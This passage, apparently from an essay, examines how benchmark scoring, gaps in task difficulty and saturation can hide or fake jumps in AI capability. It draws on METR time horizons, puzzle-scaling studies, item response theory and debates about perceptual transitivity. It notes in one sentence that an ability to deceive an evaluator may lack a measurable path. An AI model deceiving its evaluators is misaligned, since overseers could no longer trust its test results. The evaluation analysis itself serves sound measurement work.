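The midpoint comes early partly because of how logarithms work. The models wrote their answers one character at a time, choosing from 41 characters. A model that starts by giving each character an equal chance and ends almost certain of the right one reaches its midpoint when it gives the right character a probability of 1/√41, or about 16%. Another character may well be more likely at that stage, and the model passes only if every character is right.

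Later points in the rise correspond to much more usable ability:

| Share of the total rise in log-probability | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0–10% |
| 50% | 0–15% |
| 75% | 30–65% |
| 90% | 50–90% |

Log-probability gave an early sign that the ability was developing, but a poor indication of when it would be usable. If log-probability passes its midpoint at step 1,000, accuracy could pass 50% anywhere between steps 3,000 and 15,000. A developer can't locate that midpoint during training, because it depends on the final value.

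Billa also trained a simple classifier to read the right character from a model's internal state. Just before the smallest model learned to reverse a string of five digits, it got 2% of the strings right, while the classifier got 83% of single characters right. Part of this gap comes from comparing whole answers with single characters. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would get all five characters right about 39% of the time. That is still well above 2%, so the model seems to have held information that it couldn't yet use.

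The choice of score also determined whether an internal change counted as an early warning. Early in training, the models' internal states for each task collapsed into fewer dimensions and then spread out again. In the model with 85 million weights, the low point on the harder tasks came before accuracy reached 50% in 89% of cases, but before the log-probability midpoint in only 22%.

These tasks are simple, and Billa estimates that the 144 combinations amount to about 48 independent observations, because the levels of a task are closely related. A larger model with 2.8 billion weights learned a logic task more slowly. Its accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Accuracy can therefore rise gradually too, even though each answer is either right or wrong.

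### Does a smooth measure rule out a jump?

Every rising series of results is smooth under some score, so a smooth curve does not rule out a jump. Suppose four successive models succeed on 1%, 2%, 3% and 80% of attempts at a task. If a tester labels these results levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks perfectly even. The new score keeps the models in the right order but hides the only large change. A tester can also make any gradual rise look like a jump by placing a pass mark in the middle of it.

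A smooth measure is better evidence if the tester had a reason to choose it before seeing the results, and better still if it correctly predicts the scores of untested models. Schaeffer and colleagues used ordinary measures, so their argument is stronger than the relabelling trick. If log-probability and accuracy both improve on the same items, a single gradual improvement is a natural explanation for both.

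Another possible explanation is that a smooth measure can be the sum of many small breakthroughs, as the experiments on hidden breakthroughs in training showed. A curve can also be smooth for every real model and still get steeper as models grow. Suppose success follows a logistic curve in the diversity of the training data, and the curve gets steeper with model size. The same small increase in diversity might then raise success from 48% to 52% in a small model and from almost zero to almost 100% in a very large one. Both curves are mathematically smooth, but a tester would reasonably call the large model's rise a jump. Zhao similarly defines a candidate for emergence as a sharp change that a series of smooth curves approaches.

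There are also theoretical reasons to expect some real thresholds. In one model that Zhao describes, a network learns many separate regularities in its data, and an ability appears only when enough of them connect to form a usable whole. The ability can therefore appear suddenly even when the number of regularities grows steadily. This is a simplified model, and nobody has shown that large language models work this way.

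In "grokking", a small model first memorises its training examples, then much later, and quite abruptly, begins to solve new ones. Researchers studied this in models that had learned a form of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found that parts of the solution had been developing gradually before the jump. To track those parts, they first had to work out how the finished model did the sum. A tester waiting for an unknown ability can't do this, because there is no finished model to study yet.

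A jump in the completion rate is real even if a smoother measure could have predicted it, because the model used to fail the task and now usually succeeds. But the smoother measure can be evidence against the claim that the change came without warning, or that it required a sudden change inside the model.

### Prediction and harm

Partial credit is particularly useful for prediction when a model is still far from completing a task. Suppose a tester compares two models on the 32-step task, one 80% reliable per step and the other 90%, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the tester can mark every step separately, about 6 runs per model are enough. Counting only completed tasks would take more than 200, because both models nearly always fail. In ten runs, the 90% reliable model has a 71% chance of never finishing, which would give it the same completion score as a model that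 can't do any of the steps.

This advantage mostly disappears near the top of the scale. To distinguish 98% from 99% reliability, the tester would need about 70 runs with separate marks or about 90 with completions alone. Completion rates are also hard to predict there, because a one-point error in estimated reliability changes the prediction by about 20 points.

A continuous score also requires something to measure besides success or failure. In an arithmetic problem, a tester can track the probability of the right answer, but a long task that a model can solve in many ways has no single right answer to track. "The Last Ones" has step counts because its designers built a deliberate path through the network. An ability like deceiving an evaluator may have no such path, and a tester who invents marks for partial success may end up tracking the wrong thing.

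The all-or-nothing score is often closer to what users and attackers care about, because a program that fails to run may be of little use even if 97% of its lines are correct. But a skilled person could take over from a model that stalls at step 28, so whether the model can finish alone is not always the right standard for judging harm. The number of steps it completes may be a better warning of that threat.

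An attacker may also be able to try many times. At 90% reliability per step, a model finishes the 32-step task in 3% of attempts but has a 29% chance of finishing at least once in ten. At 95% reliability, that chance is 88%. A company may instead need the model to succeed every time. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of ten completions in a row is only 4%, and at 99.9% it is 73%. As reliability gradually improves, the attacker's chance of success therefore jumps much earlier than the company's. A score for "at least one success" hides how unreliable a model is, while the model may already succeed occasionally without this showing in a score for "success every time".

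A score that gives credit for partial progress can hide that a model lacks the most serious ability. UK AISI / CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 software security tasks that gives credit for a series of milestones. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it did not reach the most serious milestone on any task. The strongest models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. If a later version of Kimi K3 began to reach that milestone, its overall score might rise only modestly. A count of the tasks on which it reached the milestone would show the change clearly, but until then the count would stay at zero however close the model came.

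## How gaps and ceilings in the task series hide jumps

A suite can't reveal a jump if it has no task at the difficulty where the jump happens, even with many attempts, separate results for each skill and a sensible scoring rule.

Suppose a suite has many tasks at each of four lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs: 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. A model succeeds on 90% of attempts at the two shorter lengths and 10% at the two longer ones. Its success rate falls by 80 points somewhere between 1 and 4 hours, but the results don't show how. It could slide or drop off a cliff:

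| Task length | 1 h | 1 h 25 min | 2 h | 2 h 50 min | 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Cliff | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

The tester needs tasks of intermediate length, because more attempts at the four original lengths would only measure the 90% and 10% success rates more precisely. Two hours is a good place to start, since it is twice the shorter length and half the longer one. If the model still succeeds 90% of the time there, the drop lies between 2 and 4 hours, and the tester can try 2 hours 50 minutes next. If the drop is sudden, four such tests narrow its position from a fourfold range of task lengths to a range of about 9%.

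Gaps also distort comparisons between releases. Suppose seven successive models each pass every task up to a certain length and fail every longer one, and the limit rises by 30 minutes per release, from 70 minutes to 250. If a quarter of the suite's tasks are at each of the four original lengths, the first six models all score 50% and the last scores 75%, because only the last can pass the 4-hour tasks. Steady progress then looks like a long standstill followed by a jump. A gap can also hide a real jump. If a single release had raised the limit from 70 minutes to 220, the score would have stayed at 50%.

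### METR's time horizon

The best-known series of tasks for testing AI models at increasing difficulty comes from METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed measuring a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

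To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, a kind of average in which taking twice as long and taking half as long cancel out. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(t)

P is again the chance of success, t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is the slope per doubling of task length. P is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

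The average slope on METR's original suite was about 0.6. With that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 90% of tasks that take a person 9 or 10 minutes, and on 10% of tasks that take 25 hours. Its success rate falls from 90% to 10% over a 160-fold range of task lengths, compared with at most a fourfold range in the four-length example.

When METR has only a model's overall score on a benchmark, it can't estimate the slope, so it assumes 0.6. Two models with the same overall score therefore get the same curve, even if one passes every task up to some length and none beyond it, while the other's success declines gradually. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) warns that the method can also produce large errors for horizons far from the benchmark's median task length, and encourages researchers to use results for individual tasks where they can.

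### Fitting a smooth curve to a cliff

Letting the slope vary doesn't fully solve the problem, because a logistic curve only levels off near 0% and 100%. It can't stay flat at 90%, drop, and stay flat at 10%. With equal numbers of attempts at each of the four lengths, the best fit has a slope of about 1 per doubling:

| Task length | 15 min | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
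| Fitted curve | 96% | 73% | 27% | 4% |

The fit turns a fall of 80 points into one of less than 50. It also puts the horizon at exactly two hours, wherever the cliff is. If the cliff is at 3 hours 50 minutes, the model succeeds on 90% of three-hour tasks, but the curve predicts about 36%. A tester who plots the measured rates beside the curve will notice the poor fit at one and four hours, but can't check the curve at lengths with no tasks.

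A smooth average can also hide sharp differences between individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. (Each task had only six attempts, and a model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all six more than half the time.) So a 50% success rate at two hours doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of passing each two-hour task. Human completion time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model, and success rates might fall much more steeply if tasks were ordered by those missing factors.

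In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern more widely in METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models predicted about 60%.

Nguyen and Fithian also tested the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and used the same spline for every model. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person half an hour were therefore hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes.

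A flat stretch can make a small improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model's success rate declines from 51% on two-minute tasks to 47% on 30-minute tasks, so its horizon is about 4 minutes. If a new model does 3 points better at every length, its horizon is 30 minutes. On a steep stretch, a model could improve a great deal while its horizon barely moved.

The spline predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models the two fits nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is not a reason to doubt their horizons. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks may contain other flat or steep stretches, which checks on a straight-line model wouldn't detect. Their spline might also miss a narrow cliff, because its shape can change at only four interior points.

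### Running out of long tasks

METR's larger difficulty has been a shortage of long tasks. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, this made the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 considerably more certain. The estimate went from 4.8 hours, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 21 hours, to 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours.

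The revision also changed the apparent size of the steps between models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one, while the step from o3 to GPT-5 grew from a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. These changes are all within the margins of error, but they show how much the choice of tasks can affect whether a release looks like a jump.

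METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In the blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The intervals widened by 14%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error that affects all the times equally changes every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the trend. The trend could be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, because the longest tasks would then appear shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

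Uncertainty in human completion times also limits how closely a tester can space the tasks in a series. Judging from ErnestScribbler's figures, people's times on the same task typically vary by a factor of about 2.3, and the geometric mean of four such times is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. If adjacent tasks differ by less than that, some will probably be in the wrong order, which can make a sudden drop in success look gradual.

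Models soon outgrew the revised suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite was nearly saturated. The lower limit is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper limit is about 12 times that estimate. Both models took the same tasks, so their errors are related and a direct comparison would be more precise than these limits suggest. Even so, the estimated 2.3-fold rise is hard to distinguish from the 1.5-fold rise that a 131-day doubling time would predict. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the recent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact, since Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks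 in the suite and METR could no longer put a clear upper bound on its ability.

METR then estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It would have been hard to tell a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 50.

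METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

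Progress was weaker on tasks that depend on judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Like the most serious ExploitBench milestone, this task has a floor, because the count of useful designs stays at zero no matter how close the models come to producing one.

### Raising the difficulty one notch at a time

Puzzles avoid some of these problems because a tester can generate them at any size. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made each puzzle larger in small steps and gave models 25 attempts at each size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles reliably but failed completely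 on large ones.

Critics argued that some of this collapse came from the test. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the models had to write out every move, even when the list exceeded their output limit. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. A perfect player would then score 100% at 12 disks and zero at 13. When Lawsen asked for a short program that generates the moves instead, several models could handle 15 disks.

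In River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, the player must ferry pairs of people across a river without leaving anyone in an unsafe group. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the grader was failing models on impossible tasks.

These objections don't explain all of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves, although it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that the models also often reasoned less as the puzzles got harder, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

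Utsho and colleagues ran a similar experiment with nine kinds of puzzle and six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. A program checked each answer against the exact rules. Accuracy was high on easy puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a threshold that varied by puzzle. Models newer than those Apple tested therefore still had sudden, or at least steep, drops in accuracy.

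The researchers expected accuracy to decline gradually if the models were really reasoning, and abruptly if they were relying on familiar patterns. But an abrupt decline is doubtful evidence of relying on patterns, because a constant error rate per step can also produce one, as in the 32-step example. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the Tower of Hanoi 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12.

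Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, this roughly squares the success rate, which lowers it by at most 25 points (from 50% to 25%). If adding one disk lowers the true rate by 60 points, such errors can't fully explain the drop. The model may have reached an output limit, lost track of the disks' positions or ended its answer early.

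Adding one piece also lengthens the solution much more in some puzzles than in others. In Checker Jumping, where two rows of checkers have to swap sides, going from 10 checkers per side to 11 lengthens the shortest solution from 120 moves to 143. In the Tower of Hanoi, going from 10 disks to 11 lengthens it from 1,023 to 2,047. Some puzzles don't get steadily harder as they get larger. In one common type of logic puzzle, a player chooses true or false for each variable to satisfy a list of conditions. Random puzzles of this type are hardest at about 4.26 conditions per variable, so a tester who orders them by the number of conditions would see success fall and then possibly recover.

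### A finer scan for a cliff

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested for cliffs directly by building simulated tasks in which an AI agent must track a changing situation, such as where objects are in a set of rooms. They varied how many things the agent had to track (5, 10, 20 or 40) and how many conditions linked them (1, 2, 4 or 6), and ran the agent 100 times at each of the 16 combinations.

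A fall counted as a cliff only if a test at the 1% significance level showed that the true success rate dropped by more than 30 points between neighbouring settings. With 100 runs per setting, this requires a measured drop of roughly 40 to 45 points. In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with 5 things to track and never with 20 or more. With 10, its success depended on the number of conditions.

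Each step in this grid doubles the number of things to track, so success could still decline gradually between 10 and 20. Song and Cai therefore ran a finer scan with the number of conditions fixed at one, and put the boundary at 14.04. Since the number of things is always whole, this figure probably comes from interpolating between tested sizes. It shows roughly where success crosses a threshold, but a gradual decline from 10 to 20 could cross that threshold at the same point.

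They also chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because pilot runs had shown a drop of at least 20 points between neighbouring levels for both models they tried. It was the only candidate to meet all their criteria. This makes the task well suited to studying such drops but poorly suited to estimating how common they are. Performance on the other two tasks, navigation and software tool use, also went from reliable success to failure, though the boundary had a different shape in each.

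Changing the model moved the boundary but did not remove it:

| Model | Things tracked at the boundary |
|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.9 |

Song and Cai say that stronger models reach the boundary later, but these figures don't support that very well. GPT-4o mini did best, although it is a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o. All four models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, so the experiment doesn't show whether current models still have such boundaries.

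Errors in the agent's written record of the situation gave some warning before the agent failed. In Haiku 4.5's failed runs near the boundary of the object-moving task, the record was on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action and 39% accurate at that action. In 78% of those runs, the agent lost track of the situation before it took an invalid action, and in the rest both happened at the same step. A tester who scored only the final result would miss this decline.

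### Why precision collapses near 0% and 100%

Psychologists who design tests have a formula for how much one attempt at an item reveals about ability. On a logistic curve with slope a, the information from an item is:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A task gives the most information about ability when the model's chance of success is 50%. At 98%, it gives about one-thirteenth as much. The typical error in estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, so it is about 3.6 times larger at 98% than at 50%.

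The formula combines two effects. Near 98%, chance moves the score less than it does near 50%, which helps. But a change in ability also moves the score much less there, and this effect is stronger. For 100 items with a slope of 1, the figures are:

| | Success near 50% | Success near 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the score | 5 points | 1.4 points |
| Rise in the score from one more unit of ability | 23 points | 1.3 points |
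| Typical error in estimated ability | 0.20 units | 0.71 units |

A saturated benchmark therefore has small error bars on its scores but large ones on the ability estimated from them. In the middle of the range, 100 items can easily detect a one-unit gain in ability. Near the ceiling, the same gain is smaller than the typical error in a single score, and matching the precision at 50% would take nearly 1,300 items. Precision also falls near a floor. METR gives a related reason for not publishing 99% time horizons: they would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks would have a large effect on them.

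If a model passes every item, the best-fitting ability is infinite, so the results support only a lower bound on its ability. A model that passed all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more, with one attempt at each, could still have a true failure rate on similar tasks anywhere from nearly zero to about 9%.

A benchmark measures ability well only over a limited range. With 1,000 items, a tester can make it very precise at one ability level or fairly precise over a wide range. Suppose all the items have a slope of 2. If they all have difficulty 0, the typical error is about 0.03 for a model of ability 0, but 0.86 for a model of ability 4. If the tester instead puts 200 items at each of the difficulties −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, the error is about 0.07 for both models and stays below 0.08 for any ability in between. The second design is usually better for detecting jumps, because nobody knows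 in advance how capable the next model will be.

### Choosing items to suit the model

An adaptive test gets more information from the same pool of items by choosing which to give during the test. The tester starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative item for that level, and updates the estimate after each answer. The items get harder if the model keeps passing and easier if it keeps failing. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* applies this method to language models and reports more valid and less variable results on MMLU with a fiftieth of the items.

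This works only if the tester already knows the items' difficulties and slopes, usually from earlier models' results. Adaptive selection also can't add harder items to the suite, so a model that outgrows it keeps getting the hardest items available and passing them.

Adaptive tests are prone to missing jumps in single skills. If a model of middling ability suddenly learns to do one very hard thing, an adaptive test will rarely give it items that require that skill, because the model is predicted to fail them and a predicted failure provides little information. A tester can guard against this by adding some randomly chosen items from every level and every skill. Giving successive models a shared core of items also helps, because it lets the tester pair their results.

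### Rating what tasks demand

A task series ordered by how long the tasks take people measures difficulty along only one dimension, and it doesn't suit every field. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human completion time and success on tasks that involve understanding video.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), by Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes test items using a system called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). A language model follows a written guide to rate each item from 0 to 5 on 18 kinds of demand, such as knowledge of a field, logical reasoning or attention. Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks. They then plotted each AI model's success rate against the level of each demand, and defined the model's ability on that demand as the level at which it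 succeeds half the time.

The ratings put items from different benchmarks on common scales, so a tester can count the items at each level and find the gaps. If a cybersecurity suite has many items at levels 2 and 5 for logical reasoning but none at 3 or 4, a model could improve a great deal within that gap without any change in its score. The tester would then know to write items at levels 3 and 4.

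Even with six levels, a model might succeed on 90% of items at level 3 and 10% at level 4, and the tester still would not know whether performance fell gradually or suddenly between them. Finer ratings would help only if the raters could apply them consistently. The language model that assigns the ratings can also be wrong about what an item requires, and a few badly rated items on either side of a sudden drop are enough to make it look more gradual.

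## Why benchmark scores do not behave like perceptions

Luce thought it obvious that, in a series of cups of coffee, neighbouring cups would taste the same while the first and last would not. Most philosophers have agreed, but a few deny that such a series can exist, and psychologists who searched for one did not find it. The disagreement depends on what "seems the same" means and on how observers respond to small differences, and test scores differ from perceptions on both points.

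### Is looking the same transitive?

The philosopher Crispin Wright argued in 1975 that it is not. De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, set out the argument, which concerns a gradual change such as a light turning from red to orange with no visible break:

1. Suppose that looking the same is transitive.
2. Choose two stages that look different, but that are so close together that every stage between them looks the same as one or the other.
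3. No stage between them can look the same as both. If one did, the two chosen stages would look the same as each other, by transitivity.
4. The stages between them therefore form two groups, one that looks like the earlier stage and one that looks like the later stage. By transitivity again, everything in one group looks different from everything in the other.
5. Where the groups meet, the colour must visibly change. But the light changed with no visible break, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

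Fara (2001) defends transitivity in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, arguing that without it people would have to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, so does the other. For a row of thirty colour patches running from red to orange, this truism leads to the same paradox as the sweet coffee, unless some neighbouring pair looks different.

Fara had already made the case in a doctoral thesis, *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, written under the name Graff (1997). People usually compare such patches one pair at a time, and patch 15 may look different beside patch 14 than it does beside patch 16. Separate comparisons therefore can't show that "looks the same as" is not transitive. In the same way, "taller than" is still transitive if Michael was taller than Graham in 1990, Graham was taller than Dan in 1985, and Dan was taller than Michael in 1995.

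The thesis also counts against the idea that people have a fixed limit below which they see no difference. An observer with such a limit might be unable to tell two clock hands apart unless the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Hands pointing to twelve and two would seem to be in the same position, and so would hands pointing to two and four, but hands pointing to twelve and four would not. If the hands are opaque and equal in size, the middle one should seem to cover both of the others, yet the observer is supposed to see those two in different places. Graff concludes that no such observer is possible. Ordinary eyesight would be impossible too if it differed from this observer's only in degree.

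De Clercq and Horsten reply that Fara interprets Wright's "continuous" change too mathematically. Wright needed only a series in which successive stages look the same, and limited eyesight guarantees that one exists. Suppose an observer can't detect any difference smaller than d but can detect some larger ones. If a series runs in steps smaller than d between two stages the observer can tell apart, there must be a first stage that looks different from the start. The stage just before it looks the same as both the start and its successor, even though those two look different from each other.

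Fara could avoid this result by denying that such a limit exists. On that view, a clock's hour hand may look as if it has moved within twenty seconds without anyone noticing. De Clercq and Horsten find this absurd, because people would then have no direct way of knowing whether two things look the same to them.

If people never perceive changes smaller than d, they never perceive change when there is none, but stationary objects sometimes seem to quiver. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, answer this objection by applying this limit on perception only to experiences that arise in the normal way, since a single genuine failure is enough to refute transitivity. They add that such a failure need not threaten the truism about red, because three patches can all look red even if the first and third look like different reds.

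Benj Hellie brought random variation into the debate in *Noise and perceptual indiscriminability* (2005). According to Pelling's *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability* (2008), Hellie holds that people see colours inexactly and that this makes transitivity fail. For example, each patch might look as if its shade lies somewhere within a range, so the ranges of neighbouring patches can overlap while those of distant patches do not. Pelling thinks Hellie never conclusively showed that colour vision is inexact, but argues that some experiences violate transitivity either way.

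Noise also limits Luce and Goodman's indirect comparison, which distinguishes two matching things by comparing each with a third. Morrison's *Triangulating How Things Look* discusses someone who can distinguish two points only if they are more than a millimetre apart. If that limit were exact, the person could use this method to detect a gap of one nanometre. But real judgments vary from one attempt to the next. If they scatter by about a millimetre, moving a point by a nanometre changes the chance of a "different" answer by at most about one in 2.5 million. Detecting that change would take roughly 25 trillion comparisons of each pair.

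### Searching for a chain of matches

Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, think most philosophers have misunderstood the facts. When people see the same pair of stimuli many times, they sometimes call it "same" and sometimes "different", even if the two are physically identical. One answer therefore can't settle whether two stimuli match, and an experimenter has to calculate it from the probabilities of the answers. Psychologists have three standard methods:

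- They ask which of two stimuli is greater. The match for a given stimulus is the one that people call greater half the time.
- They ask whether two stimuli are the same. The match is the one that people call "different" least often.
- They let people adjust one stimulus until it seems to match the other. The match is the centre of all the settings.

In every known case, these methods give each stimulus exactly one match. The match can differ physically from the stimulus, because position affects appearance. For example, a 100 mm line on the left of a screen might match a 102 mm line on the right. If matching also works in reverse, the match for the 102 mm line is the 100 mm line. A chain of matches between left and right then alternates between these two lines and never reaches one that looks different.

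Dzhafarov and a co-author had earlier proved that any chain of matches whose ends don't match must contain one of two short patterns. Either four stimuli alternate between two positions and the first does not match the fourth, or three stimuli occupy three positions and the first does not match the third. Experimenters who rule out both patterns therefore rule out such chains of any length.

Earlier experiments tested the four-stimulus pattern using dot positions, flower-like shapes or line lengths. Participants alternated between adjusting the left stimulus to match the right one and doing the reverse. Their settings changed over time, but not steadily in one direction.

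In the 2014 experiment, Dzhafarov and Perry tested the three-stimulus pattern on three university students, including Perry. Each sat in the dark, 90 cm from a screen that showed three circles in a triangle. Every circle had a fixed dot at its centre and a movable dot to one side. The participant used a trackball to move the dot in one circle until it seemed to match the position of the dot in another, then adjusted the third circle to match the one they had just set, and so on around the triangle. A random displacement before each adjustment stopped participants from leaving the dot where it was. Each participant completed ten clockwise and ten anticlockwise sessions, with 219 recorded adjustments per session.

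If matching is transitive, each trip around the triangle should return a dot to where it started, apart from random error. The dot may wander over many trips, but its average change per trip should be zero. If matching is not transitive, each trip could end a little to one side of its starting point, and the dot would drift across the circle.

Dzhafarov and Perry ran 108 tests for such a shift. None was significant at the 1% level, and two were significant at the 5% level, where chance would produce about five. Most of the average changes were a few seconds of arc. One pixel was about 60 seconds of arc, which is roughly the smallest gap that normal eyesight can resolve. They estimate that the experiment would almost certainly have detected an average shift of one pixel, and that even the weakest test had a better than even chance of detecting a shift of half a pixel.

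This is good evidence against large violations in this task, but it comes from only three people, one of whom knew the hypothesis. A very small shift, or one that often changed direction, could have gone undetected. Dzhafarov and Perry claim only that nobody has evidence of such chains.

The result also depends on the definition of a match. If two stimuli count as matching whenever people call one of them greater between 25% and 75% of the time, each stimulus has many matches, and it is easy to build a chain in which each stimulus matches the next but the first and last don't match. Luce adopted a definition of this kind in later work. Dzhafarov and Perry accept that it produces such chains, but they say that using it to argue against transitivity is like arguing that equality between numbers isn't transitive because approximate equality isn't.

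A philosopher could object that the dispute was about how things look to one person on one occasion, which an average over hundreds of adjustments doesn't measure. That objection doesn't carry over to AI testing, because a tester wants to know a model's true success rate, which is itself an average over unlimited attempts.

### A score's random error can shrink

Eyesight limits what a person can see at a glance, but an experimenter can learn more by averaging many glances. In Dzhafarov and Perry's experiment, averaging 720 changes reduced the typical error to between about 2 and 9 seconds of arc, much smaller than any change a participant could see. Testers gain precision in the same way by adding items and runs.

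This means that the margin of error belongs to the test and not to the models. Suppose three models have true success rates of 50, 54 and 58%, and happen to score exactly that on separate sets of items. A tester would reach these verdicts:

| Items per model | Margin of error (points) | 50% against 54% | 54% against 58% | 50% against 58% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.8 | Indistinguishable | Indistinguishable | Indistinguishable |
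| 800 | 4.9 | Indistinguishable | Indistinguishable | Different |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | Different | Different | Different |

The models are the same in every row, but only the test with 800 items gives an intransitive result. The smallest test can't separate any of the models, and the largest separates them all.

As with Halpern's robot, the intransitivity comes from the rule for treating scores as alike, not from the success rates, which are ordinary numbers. In Luce's theory, the just noticeable difference depends on the drinker's perception, whereas a tester's margin depends largely on the testing budget. Two testers could therefore sort the same models into different groups without either making a mistake.

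In practice, the cost of testing still limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 percentage points between two models that score near 50% would take about 4 million separate items per model.

Head-to-head comparisons can be intransitive even without random error. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Testing more users would only confirm the cycle. Success rates on a fixed set of tasks can't form such a cycle, because each model has a single number.

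### Neighbouring tasks may need different skills

Arguments about perception usually assume that physically close stimuli produce close responses. De Clercq and Horsten assume that the quantity changes smoothly and that a small enough change makes no difference to the observer. Dzhafarov and Perry assume that the match moves in proportion to the stimulus within a small region.

These assumptions are reasonable for sugar in coffee. Adding a hundredth of a cube won't introduce a different taste, and an experimenter can always mix a cup halfway between two others. But the time a person needs for a task doesn't determine which abilities it requires. Two tasks may each take an hour, one using only text and the other requiring the person to read a circuit diagram. A model that can't interpret images might always pass the text task and always fail the other. GPT-5 passed some of METR's tasks of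 about two hours every time and failed others every time, which suggests that such differences are common.

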